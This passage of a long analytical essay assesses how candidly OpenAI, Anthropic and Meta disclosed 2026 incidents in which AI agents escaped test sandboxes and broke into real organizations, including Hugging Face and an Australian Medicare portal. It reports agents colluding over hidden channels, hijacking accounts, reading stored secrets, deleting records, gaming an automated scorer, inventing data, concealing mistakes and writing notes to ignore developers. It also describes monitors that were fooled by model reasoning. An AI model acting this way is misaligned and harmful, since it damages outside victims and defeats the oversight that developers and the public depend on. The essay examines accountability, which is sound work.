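| August 26 | OpenAI published its technical report, which included the warnings of May and June | The public |

The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI took roughly ten days after the intrusion to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Nearly all of that delay occurred because OpenAI had not detected its models' involvement. On July 17, it even contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

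OpenAI discovered its role almost by accident. While investigating the alert of July 19, its staff found Hugging Face login credentials that the agents had collected, and they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because of the attack, and OpenAI realized that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role the next day. On the breach itself, OpenAI therefore did badly at monitoring but very well at disclosing quickly.

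Staff had noticed the earlier escapes, so monitoring problems cannot fully explain OpenAI's silence about them. The escape in May breached a safety boundary, so it arguably counted as a serious incident even though it hurt nobody. The public learned three months later that staff had seen it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published with the technical report, says that the leaders handling the July 5 shutdown were not aware of the agents' message channel or of how much the messages mattered. This is a little surprising, since on-call staff had traced the June 27 alert to such a channel only eight days earlier. If the explanation is right, the warnings did not reach those leaders. The EPA's Audit Policy would not have given a polluter extra time to disclose for that reason, but OpenAI faced no equivalent rule.

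### How the first account changed

OpenAI (2026) announced its role under the title "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation." The title made an attack by OpenAI's models sound like a joint project. The text was much franker, since it attributed the attack to OpenAI's models and called it "an unprecedented cyber incident." It also described the findings as preliminary, which was reasonable a day after the discovery. Several parts of the account later changed or grew:

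| OpenAI's account on July 21 | What came out later |
|---|---|
| Its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally" | The alert concerned OpenAI's own network, and OpenAI linked it to the attack with Hugging Face's help |
| The models were trying to obtain the solutions to a test | They could already produce the answers, and mostly wanted to learn how the test was scored |
| One of the models was a "pre-release model" | It was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release |
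| Hugging Face was the only victim it named | Agents had also used four accounts on four other services |
| It did not mention earlier warnings | Staff had noticed agents escaping in May and had received an alert in June |

On July 28, OpenAI added the dated corrections about the prototype and the four accounts to the top of the original post. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that such changes are not a failure of public reporting, and that making them silently would have been. This seems right, and OpenAI deserves a good mark for correction. But it was under some pressure to say more. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Delangue had called for "radical transparency" on July 25 and asked OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study.

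OpenAI's claim that it had discovered the activity internally is less excusable than the others, because OpenAI already knew on July 21 how it had found out. The claim came directly after a description of the attack on Hugging Face's servers, so readers could easily think OpenAI had caught that attack itself, although the next paragraph credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping it.

OpenAI disclosed more in the Black Hat talk, which was the first time its executives had spoken publicly about the breach, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the speakers said agents had worked together to exploit a flaw in OpenAI's own testing systems weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Willison's date-by-date summary of the talk lists what the agents did in May and June, but it does not include the internal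 team's observation in May or the alert of June 27, which both appeared in the technical report three weeks later.

The report is the strongest evidence that OpenAI was willing to disclose facts that hurt it. It disclosed that OpenAI's staff had seen agents escaping in May and had let a test continue in June, neither of which Hugging Face could have known. It also admitted that agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its monitoring tool. But OpenAI had reason to think some of this would come out anyway, because Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company earlier that week and other states had asked it to preserve internal documents.

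In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) noted that the report omitted the instructions OpenAI's researchers had given the agents, and that OpenAI did not answer a question about them. The report was also less technical than the one Hugging Face had published in July, which contained code and evidence from its systems. For judging candor, it matters more that OpenAI did not fully explain why the warnings had failed to reach the right people. It said it was still reviewing how it responds to such events.

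### An outside review with a narrow scope

OpenAI also asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents behaved. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. The two groups published a 91-page analysis the same day as OpenAI's report. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face.

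The reviewers disagreed with the usual explanation of the attack, which was also OpenAI's explanation in July. They found that within hours of contacting one another, the agents had worked out how to produce answers to the test. The agents then spent most of their effort making the answers look legitimate to the automated scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. In its summary, OpenAI accepted that most agents already had the answers. OpenAI risked embarrassment by giving outsiders the raw evidence and letting them publish a less flattering account, which is a fairly strong signal of candor. METR called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

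OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to July 13. That period starts after staff had seen the warnings in May and June, and ends before the company had to decide what to tell anyone. The review therefore provides good evidence about the models but almost none about the executives. Cruise's outside investigation also had gaps, but it published executives' messages about what to disclose, whereas the messages OpenAI published came from its agents.

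### What outsiders found in September

Much of the case against OpenAI's candor comes from incidents that other people made public. In September, Sydney Von Arx and three other researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had been posting on a dormant German-language wiki. The agents had written about 18,000 posts. Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks and kept the incident hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company's legal team had discouraged an investigation.

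OpenAI confirmed the incident and said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that models had behaved in ways their developer did not intend, rather than as a security breach. It also said it was "past time" to define standards for when to share such cases, as Gizmodo reported. The distinction between misalignment and a security breach has some merit, since nobody seems to have lost data, and it resembles OpenAI's reasoning about the 2023 theft. But in August the public was trying to work out whether the attack on Hugging Face was an isolated event, and a second group of agents loose on the internet was plainly relevant to that.

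Some reporting standards did exist. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed a European code of practice that gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report certain other serious harms. Those reports go to regulators, not the public. The wiki incident fits neither category well, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, doubted that the European rules covered the prototype behind the main attack. California's reporting law has its own threshold.

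Other discoveries look more like failures to detect. Von Arx's group, the Nightingale Collective, found that OpenAI's agents had been active on RubyGems, a repository of software packages. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI's staff realized their AI was responsible only after the group's discovery. The Reuters story, reprinted in Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026), also reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence that agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on May 13, two months before the main attack. The agents apparently used the accounts that day to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers. Outside experts who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were probing for weaknesses.

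OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the May 13 event, and that it had privately told Hugging Face about the activity Wiedermann-Moeller had flagged. The reply is only partly convincing, because the report described an agent that used one exposed Hugging Face credential that day to look for a file, but did not mention two hijacked accounts or any probing. OpenAI may well have missed the rest, and neither the company nor the researchers found evidence that this activity had led to a breach or was part of the July attack. Wiedermann-Moeller argued that the July attack might never have happened if OpenAI had caught the behavior in May.

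The breach of an Australian government website is more serious, because OpenAI admits that it responded badly after finding out. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a non-public part of a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, but did not access anyone's medical records. *OpenAI Agents Hacked Australian Government Site, and Officials Weren't Notified For Months* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the government in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public.

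On September 29 OpenAI apologized and acknowledged that it should have done more to notify and work with the government promptly in the days after it discovered the breach (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). Officials heard about the breach almost three months after it happened. Part of that delay was probably because OpenAI had not yet detected the breach, but its apology shows that it was also slow to disclose the breach once it had. A few days after the apology, the company revealed that its agents had also broken into another Australian agency (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*).

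### The warnings from two employees

Also on September 29, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. The employees said the company took no additional security measures. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the article.

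The Times saw the emails, so the warning is well supported. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously. It is also unclear whether they were connected to the team that saw an agent escape in May.

Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, argued that OpenAI should replace its management. But ignoring a warning about monitoring is mainly a failure of safety, and a company can do that and still be honest about it afterwards. The emails matter for candor because of what OpenAI's August report said about the same period. It conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, but two employees had seen at the time that the monitoring was inadequate and had warned executives. Nobody had reported that exchange before the Times did, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026),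 a Chinese summary of the Times article. OpenAI's public account of the missed warnings had therefore left out one that made its executives look bad.

According to the same summary, independent security researchers had found flaws that let them read employees' internal messages, the company's code and ChatGPT users' conversations. The researchers said OpenAI at first brushed them off. Employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Altman was not deeply involved. Outsiders predicting how OpenAI will handle a security incident should therefore consider how Brockman and Stuckey have handled earlier ones, as well as what Altman says in public.

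### Six more incidents and new deadlines

On September 16, after the criticism over the wiki, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and published a procedure for reporting future ones. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes them. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face attack, had invented missing data and tried to conceal mistakes. An unreleased model had written notes to itself that included directions to ignore messages from its developers. Agents had also used an internal software service to pass messages between separate training tasks, which appears to overlap with what OpenAI had described at Black Hat.

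In two other cases, in October 2025 and January 2026, models uploaded data and an image from a task to public file-hosting sites without asking the user. Fried and Sabin do not say whether the image belonged to a real customer or whether OpenAI told anyone at the time. If the image was a customer's, OpenAI waited up to 11 months to disclose a privacy breach, but the delay matters much less if it was test material.

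Most of these incidents left outsiders with little evidence, so OpenAI could probably have kept quiet about them. Disclosing them is better evidence of candor than announcing a breach the victim had already disclosed. The timing weakens this evidence somewhat, because reporters and researchers were finding new incidents every few days and OpenAI had promised to define its standards.

Under the new procedure, any employee can flag a suspected case for review by OpenAI's safety and alignment teams. The teams then put it on one of three tracks:

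| Track | OpenAI's deadline for publishing |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | No fixed number of days |

The deadlines are strictest for cases in which outsiders have the least at stake. The Hugging Face attack and the Australian breaches would almost certainly have gone on the slowest track, which has no fixed deadline. This is partly justified, since a victim may need time to repair a flaw before it becomes public. But OpenAI could tell victims long before it tells the public, and a firm deadline for doing so would have directly addressed the failure in Australia. OpenAI says it may issue a notice before an investigation ends, but also that security and legal obligations can delay publication on any track.

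Nobody appears to have published a check of whether OpenAI has met the deadlines. The second Australian disclosure, on October 2, does not test them because it involved a third party. To check the others, an outsider would need to know when an employee flagged each case, which track OpenAI chose and when it published the result. Even then, if employees flagged 30 cases, and OpenAI published ten within six business days and decided that the other 20 did not need disclosure, the public would see a perfect record. The promise would be much more credible if an outside reviewer could read the full list of flagged cases.

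OpenAI did include one useful protection. If the reviewers decide against disclosing a case, employees who disagree can appeal to senior leaders. How much this helps depends on those leaders, and according to the Times, senior executives had dismissed the two employees' warnings in order to keep a release on schedule.

### The case for OpenAI's candor and the case against

OpenAI's defenders can point first to its speed. It announced its role a day after discovering it, while Cruise took three weeks to publicly confirm the dragging. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, argued in Fortune (2026) that the public knew about the attack only because OpenAI and Hugging Face had volunteered information that no existing policy required them to disclose. She may have overlooked the European code, but it would have required a report only to regulators.

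OpenAI had less freedom to stay silent than this suggests. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, and its investigators had already found the name of an OpenAI server in their records, so they would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI before long. Many evasive companies would also have confessed in that position, though perhaps more slowly and without inviting outside reviewers. The July 21 announcement is therefore decent evidence of candor, but weaker evidence than its speed suggests.

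As the theory of outside records predicts, OpenAI was much slower to disclose problems that nobody outside had noticed. It took three months to reveal that staff had seen agents escape in May, and it didn't disclose the wiki until researchers found it. It also admits that it did not notify Australia promptly.

A more charitable explanation is that OpenAI disclosed the worst incident first and the others were less urgent. This fits the wiki and most of the six incidents of September 16 reasonably well, but it fits the break-in at a government health portal poorly, since OpenAI has conceded that it should have acted sooner there. Another is that the company was searching months of records during a crisis and was bound to find things gradually. That probably explains some of the delays, including the one involving activity on RubyGems, but not the weeks in which, according to Reuters, OpenAI's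 leaders knew about the wiki and said nothing.

OpenAI disclosed more in early autumn, while state attorneys general, reporters and independent researchers were watching it closely. Polluting plants also report more of their own violations after an inspection, so this improvement does not show how OpenAI would behave if the attention faded. The state investigations may produce better evidence than anything OpenAI has published, because the attorneys general can demand executives' messages. The most revealing messages would show when OpenAI's leaders first heard about the May escape, the wiki and the Australian portal, and why they waited.

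## Anthropic, Meta and other AI developers after the Hugging Face breach

When OpenAI announced on July 21, 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, every other frontier developer had reason to wonder whether its own models had done something similar. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, and on August 5, Meta confirmed one by its own. All four happened during hacking tests that involved the same contractor, Irregular. OpenAI disclosed a case of its own involving Irregular on August 4, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

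The tests asked a model to break into a fictional company. The models had internet access they were not supposed to have, and they attacked real organizations. Each of the three developers had a case in which the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Because the developers had similar incidents to report within a week of one another, their disclosures are easier to compare than those of a drugmaker and an aircraft manufacturer.

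| | OpenAI: Hugging Face | Anthropic: first three incidents | Anthropic: fourth incident | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July 11–13 | From April | January | Not public by August 7 |
| When the company knew | July 20 | July 24 | August or early September | Not public by August 7 |
| When it told the victims | July 20 | July 27, though it could not reach one of them | By September 9 | Not public by August 7 |
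| When it told the public | July 21 | July 30 | September 9 | August 5 |
| Who spoke first | Hugging Face, without knowing who was responsible | Anthropic | Anthropic | The press |

### Anthropic looks through its records

Anthropic began a review two days after OpenAI's announcement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says the review covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. The company stopped all its hacking tests on the first day and identified the three incidents on the second. Its monitoring was poor, since it had missed the earliest incident for about three months, but it then took only three days to contact the victims and six to tell the public.

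The two victims Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*), so it had a fair chance of keeping them secret. It could also have skipped the search, just as carmakers that expect to delay a recall have reason not to investigate. Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence of candor than OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack, because Hugging Face already had the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

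Anthropic still faced some risk of exposure because reporters and legislators were asking about other developers, Irregular had worked on the tests, and a public software library had removed a malicious package that one of the Claude models had uploaded. But Anthropic made exposure much more likely by contacting Irregular and the victims before publishing anything. It also made silence riskier for OpenAI and Meta, which used the same contractor, so their disclosures the following week are weaker evidence of candor than Anthropic's.

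### What Anthropic got wrong the first time

The July post was detailed, but its explanation was too favorable to Claude. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." Its prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, so Anthropic reasoned that the models had mistaken real companies for part of the exercise. It also compared Claude favorably with OpenAI's models, which had exploited an unknown flaw to escape, whereas Claude had used a connection that someone had left open.

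A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added that the models had probably explained away evidence that the targets were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. On September 9, Anthropic withdrew the original explanation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed."

The evidence for the reversal was strong. Anthropic showed a fresh copy of Claude Mythos 5, the model it was most worried about, each piece of information the model had received during its attack, one at a time. The copy judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the attack, the model had clearly said so about 1% of the time.

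In July Anthropic had also stressed that its newest model stopped attacking once it identified its target as real. When researchers replayed that run from intermediate points, the model usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by chance.

Anthropic also added to its account of the damage. In July, it reported that Claude Opus 4.7 had extracted login credentials from one company and reached a database with several hundred rows of data. A diagram in its September post showed that the model had also deleted records. Anthropic did not explain whether it had known this in July. If it had, leaving out the deletion was a more serious failure than offering a mistaken theory about what a model believed.

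Anthropic's descriptions of its monitoring varied too. CTech reported that when a critic said the company didn't seem to have been looking, Anthropic replied that it had real-time monitoring but had not set it up to catch this kind of event. But according to the August post, for most tests Anthropic had only run automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards.

Anthropic deserves a good mark for correction, since it named the claim it was withdrawing and published evidence against it. It blamed the error partly on its wish to disclose quickly, which is believable. But it could have published the same facts on July 30 and left open the question of what the models believed.

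### The incident that the first search missed

The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search overlooked a set of test records, which the company found in August while gathering material for an outside review that had not yet begun. The reviewer, METR, had also reviewed OpenAI's attack.

Anthropic has not given the date it identified the fourth incident. Its August 31 post mentions only the first three and a separate British case, so outsiders can't tell whether the company already knew about the fourth and held it back for nine days.

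Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. Claude reviewed 9.2 million of them, selected by an automated scan, and found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity," so there may have been milder ones. The method is also weak because it relied on Claude to check Claude's own behavior. In a separate test, Anthropic found that some of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 attack because the model's written reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

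An outsider, the UK AI Security Institute, disclosed the British case. The institute is a government body that tests frontier models. On August 4 it announced that two models had taken 19 actions against real people and organizations during its tests in July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, so the disclosure was embarrassing for it too. Anthropic left this case out of its September assessment and said it planned to study the case later.

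### Anthropic's outside review

Anthropic's agreement with METR covers more than OpenAI's. OpenAI had limited its reviewers to one week of the agents' activity. Anthropic promised to give METR records from outside the period of the incidents, and said its employees could share confidential information with METR. The work was to last eight weeks, with an extension if both sides agreed.

Interviews with employees matter most for judging candor. Sabin reported that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs weeks before the main attack. Anthropic says neither it nor Irregular knew about the open internet connection until the July review, but so far only the company's own account supports this. METR could ask the people who ran the tests.

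OpenAI, however, had already published its METR review when Anthropic was still planning one, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. A promise of wide access is also worth less than a published report by reviewers who had that access. And METR depends on developers for access to their models, so even if it is scrupulous, it has some reason to avoid offending them.

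### Meta's short statement

The public first heard about Meta's incident from The Information, a technology news site. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and cited a person who said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta then confirmed that one of its models had broken into another organization, but did not name the model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test* (2026).

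Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the model internet access, and that it had acted "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies" (The Star, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The comparison made the event sound routine and added almost no facts. Huo (2026), in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*, called the statement "very brief and vague."

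Meta also blamed its contractor more plainly than Anthropic did. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and said it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. A person familiar with the cases told Axios that the companies had not fully agreed on how the tests should run, which fits Anthropic's account better than Meta's.

A letter from Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (U.S. Senate, 2026) is a useful guide to what Meta had not disclosed. On August 7 she asked Meta for a timeline of the incident, including when it had detected the activity and when it had notified the victim. She also asked whether the company had told any federal agency and whether its models had broken into anything before. Anthropic had published most of its own timeline six days after finding its incidents.

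Meta may have had a good reason for saying so little. It might have learned of the break-in only days earlier, and *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes its promise of "a full retrospective once we have all the facts." Meta launched a new coding agent on the day the story broke, which gave it a motive to keep quiet, but no evidence shows that it delayed anything for that reason. It would be unfair to call Meta slow without knowing when it learned of the break-in. Its August statement was clearly the weakest of the three companies' disclosures in how complete it was and whether it came unprompted.

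### What silence could mean

Comparable announcements from Google DeepMind or xAI are hard to find, and so are denials. News coverage of that summer's incidents dealt with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British institute, and does not show whether leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba had anything to report.

A developer might be silent because its models never broke into anything, because it never checked, or because it checked and kept the result to itself. It might also have told a regulator privately. As in Dye's model, outsiders can't tell which of these explains the silence.

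A hypothetical example shows how little an outsider can infer from a developer's silence. Suppose half of all developers have had such an incident, 60% of those search their records and find it, and 70% of those that find it disclose it. Then 79 developers in 100 say nothing. Fifty of them had no incident, 20 had one but never looked, and nine found one and hid it. An outsider who assumed that a silent developer was hiding an incident would be wrong almost nine times in ten, and one who assumed that it had had no incident would be wrong more than a third of the time.

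A developer with a clean record could set itself apart from the others by saying how many test runs it had searched, which dates and contractors the search covered, and what it would have counted as an incident. In July, Anthropic urged other developers to do similar reviews. Falsely reporting a clean search would be riskier than staying silent, since a contractor, a victim or an employee could contradict the report. An honest report could also be mistaken, as Anthropic's first search shows.

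Outsiders have some access to the silent companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside developers, in which Google took part alongside Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment ended in mid-March, before most of the known break-ins. In May, Google and xAI agreed to let a US government center test their unreleased models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). Officials may therefore hold records the public has not seen.

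Both companies had earlier been slow to publish test results. British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" over a late and thin safety report for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, which the company defended (Fortune, 2025). xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and an adviser said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities but gave no details of the results (Fortune, 2025). These habits make a failure to disclose slightly more plausible, but they are weak evidence about whether either company had an incident.

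Treating silence as innocence also rewards companies that don't search their records for incidents, because they avoid the scrutiny that follows disclosure. After Anthropic and OpenAI made their disclosures, a senator sent them letters and a congressman wanted both chief executives to testify, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026).

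### Misbehavior rates are not incident reports

Anthropic also publishes figures on how often its models misbehave. On September 22 it released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card. According to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, the model tried to escape its secure test environment in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests. Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could complete its task only by escaping.

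That number is hard to interpret without knowing what went into it, as a comparison with Anthropic's other figures shows:

| Rate | What Anthropic counted |
|---|---|
| About 80% | Runs of a simulated hacking test, modeled on the real incidents, in which Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful |
| About 30% | The same kind of behavior from two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 1.5% | Runs of impossible tasks in which Opus 5.5 tried to escape |
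| About 0.05% | Training episodes in which an earlier model, Mythos Preview, tried to get around network restrictions |
| About 0.004% | Runs in the July search that led to a real break-in (6 of 141,006) |

The training figure comes from *Section 4a*, an outside summary of that model's system card. The highest rate in the table is roughly 19,000 times the lowest, mainly because the tests put the models in very different situations. A developer can therefore lower its published rate by choosing an easier test, and a careful developer can look worse because it tested harder. Counts of hotline complaints have the same problem.

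Adversarial tests measure what a model tends to do under conditions the developer chose, so a company could publish honest results for every model and still hide a break-in. An incident report describes an actual event, so it can be checked against the victim's records, and it includes the dates needed to judge candor.

The rates don't reliably predict incidents either. Anthropic admitted that its testing before release had not revealed misbehavior as severe as what occurred. In its later simulations, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was unsure how they would behave in a real one.

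Anthropic still exposes itself to criticism by publishing the figures, since critics can quote them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that, without the released product's safeguards, the model had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of those tested. Anthropic's earlier *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low," and gave the summer's incidents as the reason. An evasive company would have been tempted to leave that estimate unchanged.

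METR's outside testing of Opus 5.5 examined whether the model would speed up AI research, and explicitly did not assess its alignment (METR, 2026). A casual reader of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) could miss this, because it mentions METR's testing just before it describes the model's excellent results on Anthropic's own alignment audit. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. This testing was separate from METR's review of the incidents, and is not evidence of how candid Anthropic was about them.

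### Tens of thousands of episodes

Four days after the Opus 5.5 release, Mills reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of model behavior that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Her sources said that many of the episodes were not yet public and that the total could grow.

This number and Anthropic's statement that it had found only four serious incidents could both be true. The episodes included failed attempts as well as successful ones, and some came from tests that tried to provoke misbehavior. Most had not caused any known harm outside the companies. Developers also run enormous numbers of tests, and a model that misbehaved in 1.5% of a million runs would produce 15,000 episodes.

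Mills's sources were anonymous and did not divide the total between the companies, so the total doesn't indicate which company had more to disclose. The episodes that matter are those that affected someone outside the company, such as one Mills mentioned in which OpenAI's agents had put 53 images from ChatGPT users online. Each developer could publish a count of these episodes by severity and say how many of the people affected it had told. Candor doesn't require a press release for every failed escape attempt in a sealed test. Anthropic said in September that it was setting up a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behavior, with criteria for what to report and when. OpenAI's procedure had gaps, but it already included deadlines.

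### Whether reputation predicted disclosure

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* ranked Anthropic first for safety, with OpenAI and Google DeepMind also in the top group. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth, and xAI had fallen to seventh.

The companies did not disclose in the order of their ranking, but timing is a poor test here, since OpenAI went first because its victim had noticed the attack. The quality of the disclosures matches the ranking better. Anthropic published the fullest account of events that no outsider had connected to the company. OpenAI was quick and detailed about Hugging Face but slow to disclose several other incidents, and Meta offered a few sentences after a press report.

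Three companies are too few to establish a pattern. They can be ranked in six orders, so a ranking with no predictive value would match by chance one time in six. The institute also gave Anthropic credit for its transparency, so the ranking partly measured what it was meant to predict. The ranking can't be tested on Google DeepMind, which placed above Meta but has no known incident to compare.

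## What can be checked about an AI developer before an incident

Before a frontier developer's next serious incident, an outsider can read its safety framework, check its position in two public rankings, and find out what the law will require of it and what its employees are allowed to say. Nearly all of this evidence describes how the company behaves in ordinary times, and some of it is much easier to imitate than the rest.

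### Promises kept, missed and rewritten

The text of a safety framework is the weakest evidence, because any company can write one. A company's record of keeping its promises is somewhat better evidence. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including commitments on outside testing and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The average for securing model weights was 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero.

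The study measured whether outsiders could confirm that a company had kept its promise. A company could therefore guard its model's weights well against theft and still score zero if it said little about how. An evasive company could raise its score by publishing more about its routine practices. OpenAI scored high but was slow to tell Australia about the break-in at a government health portal.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. This promise was easier to check because it had a deadline. Twenty companies eventually signed, and METR counted 12 with published frameworks in March 2025. One of the 12, xAI, had published only a draft, and it then missed its own three-month deadline for finishing it. Since a company only had to write a document, missing a deadline like this is a mildly bad sign, but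 meeting it is hardly a good one.

Companies can also rewrite a promise before keeping it would hurt them. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a finding from the latest AI Safety Index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. In April 2025, OpenAI had also added a clause to its framework that allowed it to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. These promises concern development rather than disclosure, and the finding does little to distinguish between the four developers because all of them retreated. But it is a reason to doubt that a company would keep a promise of openness after an incident in which openness would hurt it.

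Some revisions to safety frameworks are improvements. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising its framework again in August 2026 because of the Hugging Face breach. Outsiders can judge a change better if the company explains it. New York's new law will require developers to publish a justification within 30 days of changing their safety plans (New York State Senate, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*).

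Since January 2026, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own published framework (CalMatters, 2025). The rule covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking it with a model release, which OpenAI denied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). Enforcement makes specific promises more credible, but it also gives developers a reason to make vague ones, which are harder to violate.

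### Two rankings

The Foundation Model Transparency Index awards companies up to 100 points, one for each kind of information they disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, the average score fell to about 40, from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The 2025 edition also changed the questions and added companies, so part of the fall may reflect a harder test.

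A company can earn points on this index by describing its computing power or data sources in detail, and an evasive company loses little by doing so if those facts are harmless. Like Milgrom's salesman, it can report the favorable facts and leave out the rest. A company could also earn credit for publishing a procedure for reporting incidents, but its score would not show whether it followed that procedure.

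The AI Safety Index comes closer to measuring candor. Outside experts grade each company in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing, using evidence the Future of Life Institute gathers from public documents and a questionnaire. That evidence has included incident reporting and whistleblowing policies, but these are only a few of dozens of indicators. A company could therefore earn a good overall grade for its research and testing without ever having disclosed an incident.

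The latest edition, which ranked Anthropic first, also came out before Anthropic and Meta disclosed their break-ins. Neither ranking gives a separate grade for conduct after an incident. A future edition could add one based on when the company learned of each known incident, when it told the victim, and what it later had to correct. Companies without a known incident should get no grade instead of full marks.

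### What the law requires after an incident

Legal duties deserve more weight than rankings because developers can be penalized for breaking them. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act take effect in January 2027, although some of the Illinois requirements begin a year later. All three use the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and put heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

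Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), the bill's text as of May, defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results.
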